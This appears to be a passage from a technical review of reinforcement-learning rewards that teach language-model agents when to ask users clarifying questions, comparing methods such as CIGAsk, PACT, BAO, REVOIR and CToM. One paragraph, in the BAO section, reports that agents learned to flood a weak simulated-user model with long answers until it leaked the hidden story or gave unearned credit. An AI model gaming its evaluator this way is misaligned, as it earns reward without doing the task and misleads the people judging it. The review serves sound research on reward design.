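If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward here is 0.33. When the model being trained scored its own questions, it asked questions about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% in the standard version, where a frozen copy does the scoring.

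The information reward can help the model choose better questions, but it does little to make the model ask them. The method standardizes the reward among the questions in the same group, so a question gets a positive advantage if it adds more information than the group average and a negative one if it adds less. If a group contains only one question, that question sets the average and its information advantage is zero. The reward therefore has no effect when questions are so rare that no group contains more than one.

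The incentive to ask comes from the bonus tied to that decision, which uses a label in the dataset that marks each query as ambiguous or clear:

| | The model asks | The model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear query | −0.30 | 0 |

The next table shows the effect of removing the information reward, the bonus or both. The F1 scores are for the final answers to 1,952 test queries from PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

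| Terms in the reward | F1 | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and ask-or-not bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Information only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus clearly made the model ask. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty for missed questions, because removing the bonus also removed the reward for needed questions and the penalty for unnecessary ones. With GRPO, the reward and the penalty on ambiguous queries are interchangeable. The algorithm compares only rollouts of the same prompt, so only the difference of 0.60 between asking and staying silent matters. A reward of 0.60 for a needed question, with no penalty for silence, would train the model in the same way.

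For the same reason, a penalty for missed questions cannot make an agent start asking again once it has stopped completely. If no rollout in a group asks a question, each loses 0.30 and the advantages don't change. CIGAsk's model asked no questions when tested before reinforcement learning. But it must have asked occasionally in training, where the method samples its replies at random, or the bonus would have had no effect.

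The higher ask rate produces many unnecessary questions. Out of 100 typical PACIFIC queries, the model trained with both terms asks a question on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions are unnecessary. The model trained without the bonus asks a question on about six of the 100. The bonus therefore adds about 30 questions per 100 queries and raises F1 by 0.059, or about 0.2 of a correct answer per added question. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the user. A question about the year takes a few seconds to answer, but CIGAsk does not measure effort, so a harder question would earn the same bonus.

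The loss of useful questions seems to depend on the model. With the same method, Gemma-2-9B asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. For Zephyr-7B, the figures were 71.2% and 4.4%.

The improvement in answers is less certain than the increase in asking. With bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 instead of 0.30, the model still asked about most ambiguous queries (68.1% and 78.9%), but F1 was 0.702 and 0.703, lower than with no bonus. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in asking, however, because the model asked about ambiguous queries roughly four to five times as often with each of the three bonuses as with none.

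The method also depends on useful replies. When a weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, played the user in training, the share of ambiguous queries the agent asked about fell to 46.2%. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, Qwen2.5-3B's reply matched the user's intent only once, while Qwen2.5-7B's matched all eight times. The result fits the account of silence above, since an agent that gets unhelpful answers learns to ask less, even with a bonus for asking.

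Training with CIGAsk requires an ambiguity label for every query, which real user requests don't have. The researchers suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's answers vary over repeated attempts. When a designer shortens requests on purpose, as in UserVille, the labels are already available.

### Judging need by the agent's own mistakes

*PACT* uses four cases like CIGAsk's but has a different test for whether a question was needed. Its robot watches a simulated person at home for twelve one-hour steps a day, guesses what the person intends, and then guesses how to help. It can ask at either stage, up to a daily limit. After each step, a judge given the person's real intention checks whether the robot's guess was good enough, and a question counts as needed if it wasn't.

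The same question can therefore be needed on the first day and unnecessary on the fourth, once the robot has learned the person's habits. CIGAsk gives each query a fixed label, so it may push the model to ask about ambiguous queries that it could have resolved from context. PACT doesn't need ambiguity labels, but it does need a record of what the user wanted. Another weakness, which it shares with Sun and colleagues' evaluation rule for silent wrong answers, is that a wrong guess may have a cause other than missing information.

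The two rewards imply nearly the same policy. If we consider only the decision to ask, CIGAsk's reward favors asking when the chance that a question is needed exceeds one third. PACT's threshold is (1 + *c*)/3, where *c* is the deduction for asking, so the thresholds are equal when *c* is zero. At a threshold of one third, an agent will accept up to two unnecessary questions for each needed one, which helps explain why CIGAsk's model asked about so many clear queries. Raising CIGAsk's penalty for an unnecessary question from 0.30 to 0.60 would raise its threshold to one half.

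PACT trains with PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of other rollouts of the same prompt. If the robot misses a question and scores −1 when the prediction was higher, PPO makes silence less likely, even if the robot never tried asking. This gives the robot some incentive to start asking where GRPO would give none, but only until the predictions adjust.

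In PACT's experiments, the robot trained with this reward usually asked many questions at first and fewer as it learned about the person. It was generally more accurate than robots that never asked. PACT did not train a version without the penalty for missed questions, so the results don't show how much that penalty contributed. It also gives no value for *c*.

The same study trained another version directly on examples labeled "ask" or "don't ask". Such supervised training can, in principle, still change an agent that has stopped asking. With the standard loss, the push on *v* is 1 − *P* for each example where a question was needed. This push is largest when the agent never asks, whereas the push from reinforcement learning is close to zero there.

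Supervised examples do not always work, though. After supervised training on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, and before reinforcement learning, CIGAsk's model asked no questions about any of the test queries. PACT's supervised version did ask, but its ask rate varied considerably across people and homes. If a designer uses examples to get an agent asking again, it is worth checking the ask rate before starting reinforcement learning.

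### Why one agent hardly asks and another asks too much

Without a reward for questions, CIGAsk's model asked questions on only 8.7% of ambiguous queries. PPP's agent, also trained without a question reward, averaged 4.65 questions per task, and about half of them were bad. Both had a task reward that should have encouraged useful questions.

The starting models probably account for much of the difference. Before training, PPP's agent already asked questions on half of the vague bug reports, so nearly every group of eight rollouts contained a question to learn from. CIGAsk's model started with an ask rate close to zero, and its groups had only five rollouts. At an ask rate of 1%, fewer than 5% of such groups contain a question. CIGAsk also used a fairly high KL coefficient of 0.08, which kept the model close to its initial behavior of almost never asking.

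Incomplete requests are also more common in PPP than in PACIFIC. Twelve of every thirteen training prompts in PPP are vague, so an agent that always asks is usually right to ask. In PACIFIC, only about one query in six is ambiguous. Until the model can tell ambiguous queries from clear ones, any general tendency to ask leads mostly to questions about clear queries. Those questions earn no reward and may confuse the model.

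The tasks differ in how many questions are useful. An ambiguous PACIFIC query typically lacks one detail, such as the year. The simulated user reveals one detail at a time, so a single good question is usually enough. Even without asking, a guess between two years is right half the time. PPP's vague bug reports have lost most of their details, and each further question may recover another. PPP's preference reward may also have led the agent to ask more questions.

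Another possible cause is CIGAsk's penalty of 0.30 for a badly formed question. If the researchers kept this penalty when they removed the other two terms, a model still learning the format would have had an incentive not to ask.

Neither study varied these factors separately. One useful experiment would be to train CIGAsk's model without a question reward on AmbigNQ, another of the paper's datasets, where 79% of queries are ambiguous. If the model still hardly asked, the low initial ask rate would be the more likely cause, but if it began to ask often, the cause would more likely be the share of ambiguous queries.

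A designer should measure how often the agent asks questions before choosing a reward. An agent that almost never asks needs examples of asking or a bonus for it, since a penalty would only suppress the few questions it has to learn from. An agent that already asks on half its tasks can learn from the task reward which questions get useful answers, and a penalty is then more likely to remove the ones that don't.

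### Losing the hard questions first

An agent can also keep asking questions but stop asking the ones that matter most. Effort penalties make this likely because they apply mainly to hard questions. An agent that asks one easy question per task has a healthy ask rate, even if it never asks for the harder detail the result depends on.

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured what hard questions contribute in medical record-keeping. The study used recordings of 3,000 real primary-care visits. From each transcript, a language model drafted either the doctor's note or a list of diagnosis codes, the standard labels hospitals use for billing and records. It could then ask a simulated clinician up to five questions and revise the draft after each answer. Questions were limited to 20 words and answers to five words.

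With up to five questions, the draft included 48.8% of the facts in the real note, up from 46.9%. The F1 score for diagnosis codes rose much more, from 31.4 to 44.3 out of 100.

The researchers then had a language model grade how hard each question was to answer, from 0 to 5:

| Grade | Kind of question | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes or no | Should a follow-up be scheduled? |
| 2 | One remembered fact | What is the dose of Norvasc? |
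| 3 | Some judgment, or a choice between two or three options | Single episode or recurrent depression? |
| 4 | A fine technical distinction, or several facts combined | Is the tear in the anterior horn, the posterior horn or the body of the meniscus? |
| 5 | Several parts, or a judgment based on many facts | What type of heart failure is it, and how well does the heart pump? |

To find out how much the hard questions mattered, Cohen and colleagues replayed each session and stopped it at the first question above a chosen grade. For notes, a limit of grade 2 preserved almost all the improvement, but for diagnosis codes, the results kept improving as the limit rose to 4.

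The result for notes is less reassuring than it sounds, because the whole improvement was only 1.9 percentage points. For codes, hard questions contributed to a gain of 12.9 points. In one worked example, a draft had the wrong code for a knee injury. Its F1 score stayed at 50 after two simpler questions, about whether this was the first visit for the injury and whether the injury was in the joint or the lower leg. The third question was whether the injury involved a ligament, the meniscus, or a muscle or tendon, or was an unspecified sprain. The answer, a sprain of the medial collateral ligament, raised the score to 100.

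Stopping the session at the first hard question probably exaggerates the value of hard questions, because it also removes any easy questions that would have come later. An agent trained with an effort penalty could skip the hard question and continue with an easy one. The simulated clinician also had the correct codes' descriptions, so it could answer hard questions more reliably than a busy doctor might. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the documents, asked and answered the questions, and graded their difficulty, and no human checked its grades.

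Across all 21,309 questions in the study, harder questions were associated with slightly larger improvements. The correlation was only 0.07, and it may partly reflect the mix of tasks, since a single question could change the coding score much more than the note score. Still, it doesn't suggest that hard questions usually waste the clinician's time. About 9% of questions made the result worse. The most common fault, found in 39% of these, was asking about something the transcript or draft had already settled. A penalty for redundant questions would therefore target harmful questions better than a penalty for difficulty.

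No model in this study was trained with a question reward, but the results can be used to estimate the effect of one. Adding or removing a single code typically changes the F1 score by about 10 points, or 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the task reward were this F1 score, PPP's penalty of 0.1 for a medium-effort question would cancel the benefit of one correct code, and its penalty of 0.5 for a high-effort question would cancel the benefit of five. Training with these penalties would remove most medium- and high-effort questions, including the one that identified the knee injury if the grader considered it hard.

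PPP's own rule might not count the knee question as hard, because the simulated clinician could read the diagnosis in its hidden text. The rule would then keep the question, but only because it doesn't measure how much thought a real doctor has to put into the answer. A grader that measured this more accurately would penalize the question more heavily. Unless the designer set the penalty in proportion to the value of a correct code, the more accurate grades would lead to worse coding.

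## When the agent shifts work onto the user

A reward for easy questions can also go wrong when the agent keeps asking. Offloading means making the user do work the agent could have done itself. The question about the lights on the router is demanding, but it isn't offloading because only the user can answer it. Asking for something already in the agent's files can be offloading, however easy the question is. An agent can also offload without asking anything, by handing over an unchecked guess that the user then has to check.

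### Asking for what the agent could look up

An agent repairing the date filter might ask, "Which function compares the dates?" The agent can find this in the code faster than the user can. PPP's grades handle this case well. The bug report doesn't name the function, so the question gets a high grade, which subtracts 0.5. Without the question reward, PPP's agent increasingly asked questions like this one.

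The grade depends on what the user knows, not on whether the agent could find the answer itself, so it fails when a fact is in both the full report and the agent's files. Suppose the report gives the version of the web framework, and a configuration file in the project lists it too. The question "Which version are you using?" then gets a low grade and the same bonus as a question only the user could answer.

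Agents often ask for things they already have. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement at all. Some of the repetition was probably welcome, since many users had asked to review an action before the agent took it. In one task, though, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The same request succeeded when the agent didn't ask. The agent could have avoided the question by checking which years the site covered.

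### Asking the user to write the whole specification

An agent can also ask, "Could you describe the problem in full, with everything you know about it?" A real user then has to write the bug report they had chosen not to write. In UserVille, the full reports are about 182 words longer than the vague prompts. Typing that much at 40 words a minute takes about four and a half minutes, plus the time to find the error messages and version numbers.

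UserVille's definition of low effort still covers this question, because the simulated user only has to copy the answer from the precise prompt. The question would therefore earn the 0.05 bonus, just like "Which dates did you pick?" This is an inference from the definition, as Sun and colleagues did not test a question this broad, although participants in their user study complained about generic questions.

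The `TimeSeries` example shows a mild version of this shift. The simulator graded the agent's open question as low effort, but its answer ran to about 65 words, more than three times the length of the original request. The answer also explained which check produced the message, which a person who had typed 20 words about a confusing error might not have been able to do.

Some simulators make broad questions even more attractive. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when agents on long tasks should ask for clarification, the simulated user answers any question with all the details the researchers removed from the request. That experiment had no effort grades, but training with such a simulator would not reward an agent for working out which detail it needs, because "Anything else?" would get the same reply as a precise question.

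### Packing several questions into one message

Suppose the agent asks, "Did this work in the previous release, does it happen on other computers, and has anyone else reported it?" The user doesn't know any of the three answers. Asking the questions separately would subtract 0.3 from PPP's reward, but asking them in one message probably subtracts only 0.1, because the simulator grades each call to the `ask_user` tool rather than each question. An effort grade therefore penalizes the combined message too lightly and gives the agent an incentive to combine questions it expects the user can't answer.

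PPP's preference reward discourages bundling questions for some users and encourages it for others. A user with the preference `one_question` wants one question at a time, and the agent loses 0.5 for bundling them. An `ask_many` user wants several questions in one message. The rule for `answer_more` users counts turns, so three questions in one message count as one, which is two short of the required three.

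Asking three easy questions in one message interrupts the user once instead of three times, which many people would prefer, so bundling isn't always offloading. It becomes a problem when the agent adds questions just because they carry no penalty. A length limit could discourage this. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains a model to ask about ambiguous questions on images, and adds 0.5 to the reward if the model's question ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words. Otherwise it subtracts 0.5. This would penalize a long questionnaire, but all three questions in the example fit into 20 words. A designer can also count each question in a bundle separately.

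### Guessing and leaving the user to find the error

An agent can avoid asking questions by guessing, but the user then has to find and explain any mistakes. The training penalties listed for PPP don't cover the user's extra work, although PPP's evaluation does.

Real users do a lot of this correcting. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users corrected the work, rejected it or reported that it failed in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. They kept only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote and deleted 29.8% of it themselves.

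Asking questions would not have prevented every correction, since some followed ordinary programming errors and others came from users who changed their minds. The developers had also agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. But if a reward penalizes only questions, a session with no questions and five corrections receives no penalty, even though the corrections took the user effort.

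### Penalizing answers submitted for checking

Guessing does the most damage when an agent learns to do it repeatedly, using the user to test each attempt. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, trained agents to do less of this. They tested the method, BAO for short, on three puzzles:

- In Function-Gym, the agent has to work out a hidden formula with four variables. It can try inputs of its choice and see the outputs, and then submits the result for a test case.
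- In Telepathy-Gym, it identifies a hidden person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions.
- In Turtle-Gym, it explains the hidden twist behind a short, strange story, again by asking questions first.

The agent has 12 to 15 turns and can submit several answers. Yao and colleagues call each submission a user-involved action, because the user has to check the answer and respond. They count everything else as interaction with the environment, including the clarifying questions in the last two puzzles. The measure therefore reflects how much checking the agent leaves to the user, and a falling score doesn't mean that the agent asks fewer questions.

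They first tried a flat penalty:

reward = task reward − *w* × number of submissions.

With larger values of *w*, the agents submitted fewer answers but also solved fewer puzzles, so the trade-off did not improve. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward. A penalty on submissions trains the agent to submit less, but not to try more inputs instead. An agent that has been learning about the formula from rejected guesses therefore loses that source of information.

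BAO sets *w* to zero and adds two things. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates GPT-4o's examples of four useful habits: keeping track of what it has learned, revising a theory that an observation contradicts, planning around the number of turns left, and choosing questions that narrow down the possibilities. Between 80 and 199 examples per puzzle were enough.

During reinforcement learning, the agent loses a small amount of reward (0.002 in the main experiments) whenever it submits two answers in a row. It can submit again without a penalty if it gathers information in between. Another penalty applies when the agent fails before using all its turns, usually because it used up its text allowance on reasoning. Failing after 5 of 15 turns subtracts 0.02 from the reward for each of those 5 turns, or 0.1 in total.

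The table compares 4-billion-parameter models trained with BAO and with UserRL, an earlier method. It also includes two partial versions of BAO.

| Training | Share of actions that are submissions: Function | Telepathy | Turtle | Score: Function | Telepathy | Turtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| BAO | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
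| BAO without the penalties | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| BAO without the examples of good habits | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

BAO roughly halved the share of submissions on the first two puzzles and cut it by more than 60% on the third, without lowering any score. The penalties account for nearly all of this reduction. The examples mattered more for solving Function-Gym, where the score fell from 0.69 to 0.47 without them. An agent could avoid the penalty for consecutive submissions by taking a pointless action between guesses, but then about half its actions would be submissions, and the actual shares are well below that.

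BAO still involves a trade-off between submitting less often and scoring well. When Yao and colleagues raised the penalty for consecutive submissions from 0.0005 to 0.005, the agent's share of submissions on Function-Gym fell from 0.24 to 0.21, and its score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Function-Gym gives the clearest evidence that the user has less to do, because a program answers the agent's trial inputs. In Telepathy-Gym and Turtle-Gym, a language model answers the agent's questions. If a person had to answer them, an agent could lower its share of submissions by asking more questions, and the person would be no better off.

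The Turtle-Gym experiment also exposed a weakness in the simulated user. Qwen3-8B, a small model, played the user and judged the explanations in training, and GPT-4o did both in the final test. Agents learned to submit long answers repeatedly, which confused the small model into revealing parts of the hidden story or giving credit for things the answer didn't say. The agent trained with UserRL wrote much longer answers than BAO's agent and scored higher in training, but it kept only 15% of its training reward in the test, while BAO's agent kept 58%. A real user would have to read those long answers, and counting submissions gives the agent no reason to shorten them.

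### Counting the whole conversation

A broader measure includes everything the user reads and writes. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, define the cost of a session as

number of user tokens + 0.5 × number of agent tokens,

where tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. Agent tokens count half because reading is faster than writing. Among travel-planning sessions with equally good results, the cost ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a factor of about 70. In sessions with good results for their cost, agents tended to ask early, and users spent less effort correcting and redirecting them. This is a correlation, and easier requests may explain part of it. The researchers also acknowledge that tokens can't fully capture attention or mental effort.

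Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) count the user's corrections as well as the agent's questions in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, involves no training. Before each reply, a language model lists five things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It drafts an answer and up to five questions, simulates how the user would respond under each meaning, and estimates how good its next answer would be. It asks a question only if asking has a higher expected value, after penalties, than answering now.

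The question "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" could refer to the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. Suppose the agent gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4. If the conversation ends with the agent's answer, answering "Gwenn" is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 1, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the agent can then give the right one. Answering immediately is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as asking, and REVOIR answers.

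With a budget of *B* words, a message of *n* words has no penalty if it stays within the budget and a penalty of (*n* − *B*)/*B* if it exceeds it. If the user's budget is 50 words, a 60-word reply has a penalty of 0.2. Writing out the missing 182 words of a bug report would have a penalty of 2.64, which is more than a perfect answer is worth, so REVOIR would not ask for them if it predicted the long reply. This penalizes the broad question that UserVille's low grade allows.

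The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who could correct wrong answers. REIGN is a version of REVOIR designed to reduce uncertainty about what the user means, whether or not this would improve the answer.

| Method | Questions | Corrections | Total | Correctness of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 2.40 | 1.23 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
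| REIGN | 5.66 | 1.25 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary prompting with reasoning (ReAct) | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.57 |

REVOIR needed about half as many questions and corrections as REIGN for almost the same correctness. Both received the same number of corrections, so the whole saving came from skipping questions that wouldn't have improved the answer. As expected, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible. With the same word budgets but no corrections, it asked 5.2. ReAct's total rose from 3.8 questions without corrections to 5.1 questions and corrections with them.

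REVOIR's reliance on corrections is acceptable only if corrections take little effort and the user notices the errors. The total counts a correction the same as a question, although the user has to read an answer and find the fault before correcting it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had people judge whether the final answers in 89 logged conversations would have satisfied them. These annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases. Six of the answers that only the simulator rejected looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. The annotators missed the conflict even though they were shown the intended meaning, so a simulator that catches every such error makes guessing look safer than it is.

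### Charging for turns and words

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a training reward that covers the whole conversation. Its method, CToM, trains an agent to predict how the user would respond to a draft. In each turn, the agent asks a question, submits its last draft as final, or writes a new one. If it writes a new draft and predicts that the user would complain, it revises the draft up to three times before the user sees anything. In training, the simulated user also responds to the discarded drafts, so the agent can learn from the difference between the predicted and actual replies.

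Predicting the user's complaints is meant to find errors before the user has to. It helps only with errors the agent can foresee from the conversation. If the user never mentioned a requirement, a predicted complaint about it is just another guess, and the agent should ask the user instead.

The reward is the task score, between 0 and 1, minus 0.01 times an effort cost:

cost = 0.5 × (user turns / maximum turns) + 0.1 × (user tokens / user limit) + 0.4 × (agent tokens / agent limit).

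Neither token ratio can exceed 1, and hidden drafts don't count. For writing tasks, the maximum is 6 turns and the limits are 2,000 user tokens and 900 agent tokens. For a conversation with 4 user turns, 200 user tokens and 900 agent tokens, the terms add up to 0.33 + 0.01 + 0.4 = 0.74, which lowers the reward by 0.0074.

These weights barely penalize the agent for making the user write. On a writing task, one extra turn carries the same penalty as 1,667 extra tokens from the user, so the agent does better by asking for everything at once than by asking two short questions. The penalty for a token the user reads is nearly nine times the penalty for one they write, whereas Imai and colleagues count writing as twice the effort of reading. A designer who wants to discourage broad questions would have to greatly increase the weight on tokens the user writes.

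Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each combination of the effort penalty and the prediction training. Coding scores are the percentage of tests passed, and writing scores measure overlap with a reference document. The reply count is the average number of messages the user sent after the opening request, excluding conversations with none.

| Training | Math score | Coding score | Writing score | Math replies | Coding replies | Writing replies |
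|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 | 2.42 | 3.29 | 4.79 |
| Effort cost | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 4.69 |
| Prediction | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 | 2.23 | 2.98 | 5.00 |
| Both (CToM) | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 | 2.24 | 2.57 | 3.89 |

Prediction improved the scores in every comparison. For an agent already trained to predict, adding the effort cost reduced the user's replies by 14% on coding and 22% on writing. Scores were 2.5 points lower on math and 3.4 lower on coding, but differences of that size may be due to chance. The effort cost has a weight of only 0.01, but GRPO magnifies it when all the conversations in a group get the same task score, as it does with PPP's small bonus.

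Questions made up 0% of the CToM agent's actions on math, 2.9% on coding and 32.7% on writing. Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that the math problems are complete and the coding requests nearly so, while only the user knows most of a document's content. When they added a bonus for varying the choice of action, questions rose to between 21% and 46% of actions, and scores fell by 7.1 points on math, 2.1 on coding and 0.3 on writing.

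An agent that shows drafts instead of asking still uses the user's time. In the math task, the simulated user has the correct answer and the conversation ends as soon as the agent gives it, so the agent gets up to four attempts, each checked by the user. People who ask for help with a math problem usually can't check attempts this way. In the coding task, the simulator can compare a program with written requirements, while a real user might have to run it on several inputs. CToM's cost includes the message the user then sends but not the time spent testing.

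The measure of user effort also stops at the end of the conversation, so it leaves out any work the user does afterward. A model trained with ordinary GRPO and the same reward stopped after its first program or draft, as the untrained model did. When that first program was faulty, it passed only 30.0% of the tests on average, and the user had to repair it. CToM's agent continued past its first program and reached 46.2%. Judged by message count, the model that stopped early would seem to require little effort from the user, so Zeng and colleagues left that model out of their comparison of user effort.

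### A tally of the user's minutes

Time is a better common unit than messages or words, because it can include testing and repairs. Suppose an agent can handle the broken date filter in three ways, with invented but plausible figures:

- It asks one hard question: "Could you try a date from every year since 1980 and list the ones that fail?" This takes the user 15 minutes, and the first fix then works 90% of the time.
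- It asks three easy questions, about the dates, the report and what appeared on the screen. Each takes a minute, and the first fix works 75% of the time.
- It guesses, and the first fix works 40% of the time.

In every case, the user spends 2 minutes checking the fix. If it is wrong, they spend another *m* minutes finding the error, explaining it and checking a second fix, which works. The expected totals are 17 + 0.1*m* minutes for the hard question, 5 + 0.25*m* for the easy ones and 2 + 0.6*m* for the guess.

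| Policy | A failed fix takes 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard question | 17.5 | 19 | 27 |
| Three easy questions | 6.25 | 10 | 30 |
| Guess and be corrected | 5 | 14 | 62 |

Guessing takes the least time if a failure takes less than about 9 minutes to fix, for instance because the user sees an empty page at once. If the fix takes between 9 and 80 minutes, asking the three easy questions takes the least time. Above 80 minutes, as when a wrong report goes out to customers before anyone notices, asking the hard question takes the least time, even with the 15 minutes it requires.

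PPP's reward can't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on *m*. With all-or-nothing scoring, clipping and no bonus for silence, its expected values are 0.76 for the easy questions, 0.45 for the hard one and 0.40 for the guess. That order matches the user's minutes only when a failure takes between 30 and 80 minutes. Counting questions and corrections gives 3.25 for the easy questions, 1.1 for the hard one and 0.6 for the guess, so it always ranks the guess first and the three easy questions last. Counting words would also miss most of the work in the hard question, since 15 minutes of testing may produce a five-word reply.

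To use such a tally in training, a designer needs estimates of *m* and of the time each answer takes. A grader can estimate the answer times, but the estimate of *m* has to come from real use. Session logs like those in SWE-chat record how users correct an agent's work, but they don't separate the time a user spends on a correction from time away from the keyboard.

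## Question budgets and adjustable prices

Even with good estimates of the user's time, a designer has to decide how much reward to subtract for a question. A simpler scheme than PPP's graded penalties subtracts the same amount for every question. The designer can also set the average number of questions and let training find the penalty, or state the penalty in the prompt so that it can vary by user.

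### One price for every question

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested a fixed price on three simulated medical tasks: assessing chest or abdominal pain, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, and reviewing requests to refill a prescription. The agent asks about one finding at a time, and a program reports whether the patient has it. The agent then commits to an action, such as emergency treatment. The value of the action depends on the patient's true condition, which the agent can't see, and each question subtracts 0.03. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions therefore scores

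0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81.

Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the policy with the highest possible average reward. For the pain cases, this policy asks 3.9 questions on average. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, asked 2.5 questions before GRPO training and 1.8 afterward, so training moved it further from the optimal number.

| Task | Questions, before → after | Average reward, before → after | Reward on high-risk cases, before → after |
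|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 2.5 → 1.8 | 0.251 → 0.285 | 0.160 → 0.098 |
| Dosing | 2.8 → 1.4 | −0.022 → −0.012 | 0.396 → 0.627 |
| Refills | 2.8 → 1.3 | 0.318 → 0.431 | 0.195 → 0.032 |

The pain figures are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs. For refills, the "before" figures were measured after supervised training on example conversations.

The average reward rose in all three tasks, partly because the agent asked fewer questions, each of which reduces its reward. In the pain cases, asking 0.7 fewer questions accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.034 increase. On refills, the agent did much worse with high-risk patients, but they made up only 7 of the 60 test cases, so this lowered the average by about 0.02, while asking fewer questions raised it by 0.045. The decline on high-risk pain cases is weaker evidence because there were only two of them. In the dosing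 task, high-risk patients did better, but Murphy and Saenz attribute this to the agent's habit of treating aggressively after a single question.

The best policy at the same price asks more than twice as many questions about pain, so the price itself was not too high. Murphy and Saenz blame GRPO's use of one score for a whole conversation, which doesn't identify the question that mattered. They added a reward for each answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the dosing task, a useful answer reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 nats, a unit of information. With a weight of 0.1, it earns 0.033, slightly more than the price of the question. The agent then asked 2.7 questions, close to the best policy's 2.8. With a weight of 0.03 it asked 1.2, and with 0.2 it asked 4.1. So the agent asked about the right number of questions only when the added reward for a useful answer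 roughly offset the question's price during training. Even then, its average reward was −0.036, slightly worse than before training, because even perfect questioning adds little in this task.

A fixed price suits tasks where all questions take about the same work to answer and the designer can state an answer's value in units of task reward. If the agent can also look things up, lookups need a price too. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes a GRPO reward with one price for searching the agent's memory of the user and a higher one for asking the user. The researchers also count repeated attempts, including questions that closely resemble an earlier one.

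### A budget that sets the price

It is often easier to say how many questions users will tolerate than how much accuracy one question is worth. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, let the designer choose a question budget *d*, the average number of questions per task. Training then adjusts the price λ after each batch of 32 conversations:

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (average questions in the batch − *d*).

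The price can't fall below 0 or rise above 10. Suppose the budget is 0.75, the price is 0.20, and the agent asks 36 questions in 32 conversations, an average of 1.125. That is 0.375 over budget, so the price rises by 0.0375 to 0.2375. If the agent asks only 20 questions in the next batch, the average is 0.625 and the price falls by 0.0125 to 0.225. The price stops changing when the average equals the budget.

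The training algorithm, PPO, keeps separate predictions for the task reward and the number of questions. It rescales the two differences from prediction to the same spread and combines them:

advantage = reward advantage − λ × question advantage.

Suppose a question leads to a reward advantage of +0.5 and has a question advantage of +1. With λ = 0.2, the total is +0.3, so training encourages the question. With λ = 0.6, the total is −0.1, so training discourages it. Because of the rescaling, λ is not measured in points of accuracy, so a designer can't compare it directly with PPP's 0.1 or Murphy and Saenz's 0.03.

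A budget only sets an upper limit on how much the agent asks. If the agent asks less than the budget allows, the price falls to zero, but nothing rewards it for asking more. An agent that has already stopped asking would stay silent for the reasons described earlier.

Rajput and Vogelstein tested the method on short Python programming problems whose descriptions they took from HumanEvalComm, a benchmark that makes each description ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Their agent was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and GPT-4o-mini played a user with the full description. Accuracy is the average share of tests that the finished code passes. These are the results on 417 held-out problems, with two training runs for each budget:

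| Agent | Questions per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.856 | 0.690 |
| Budget 0.5 | About 0.45 | 0.683 and 0.719 |
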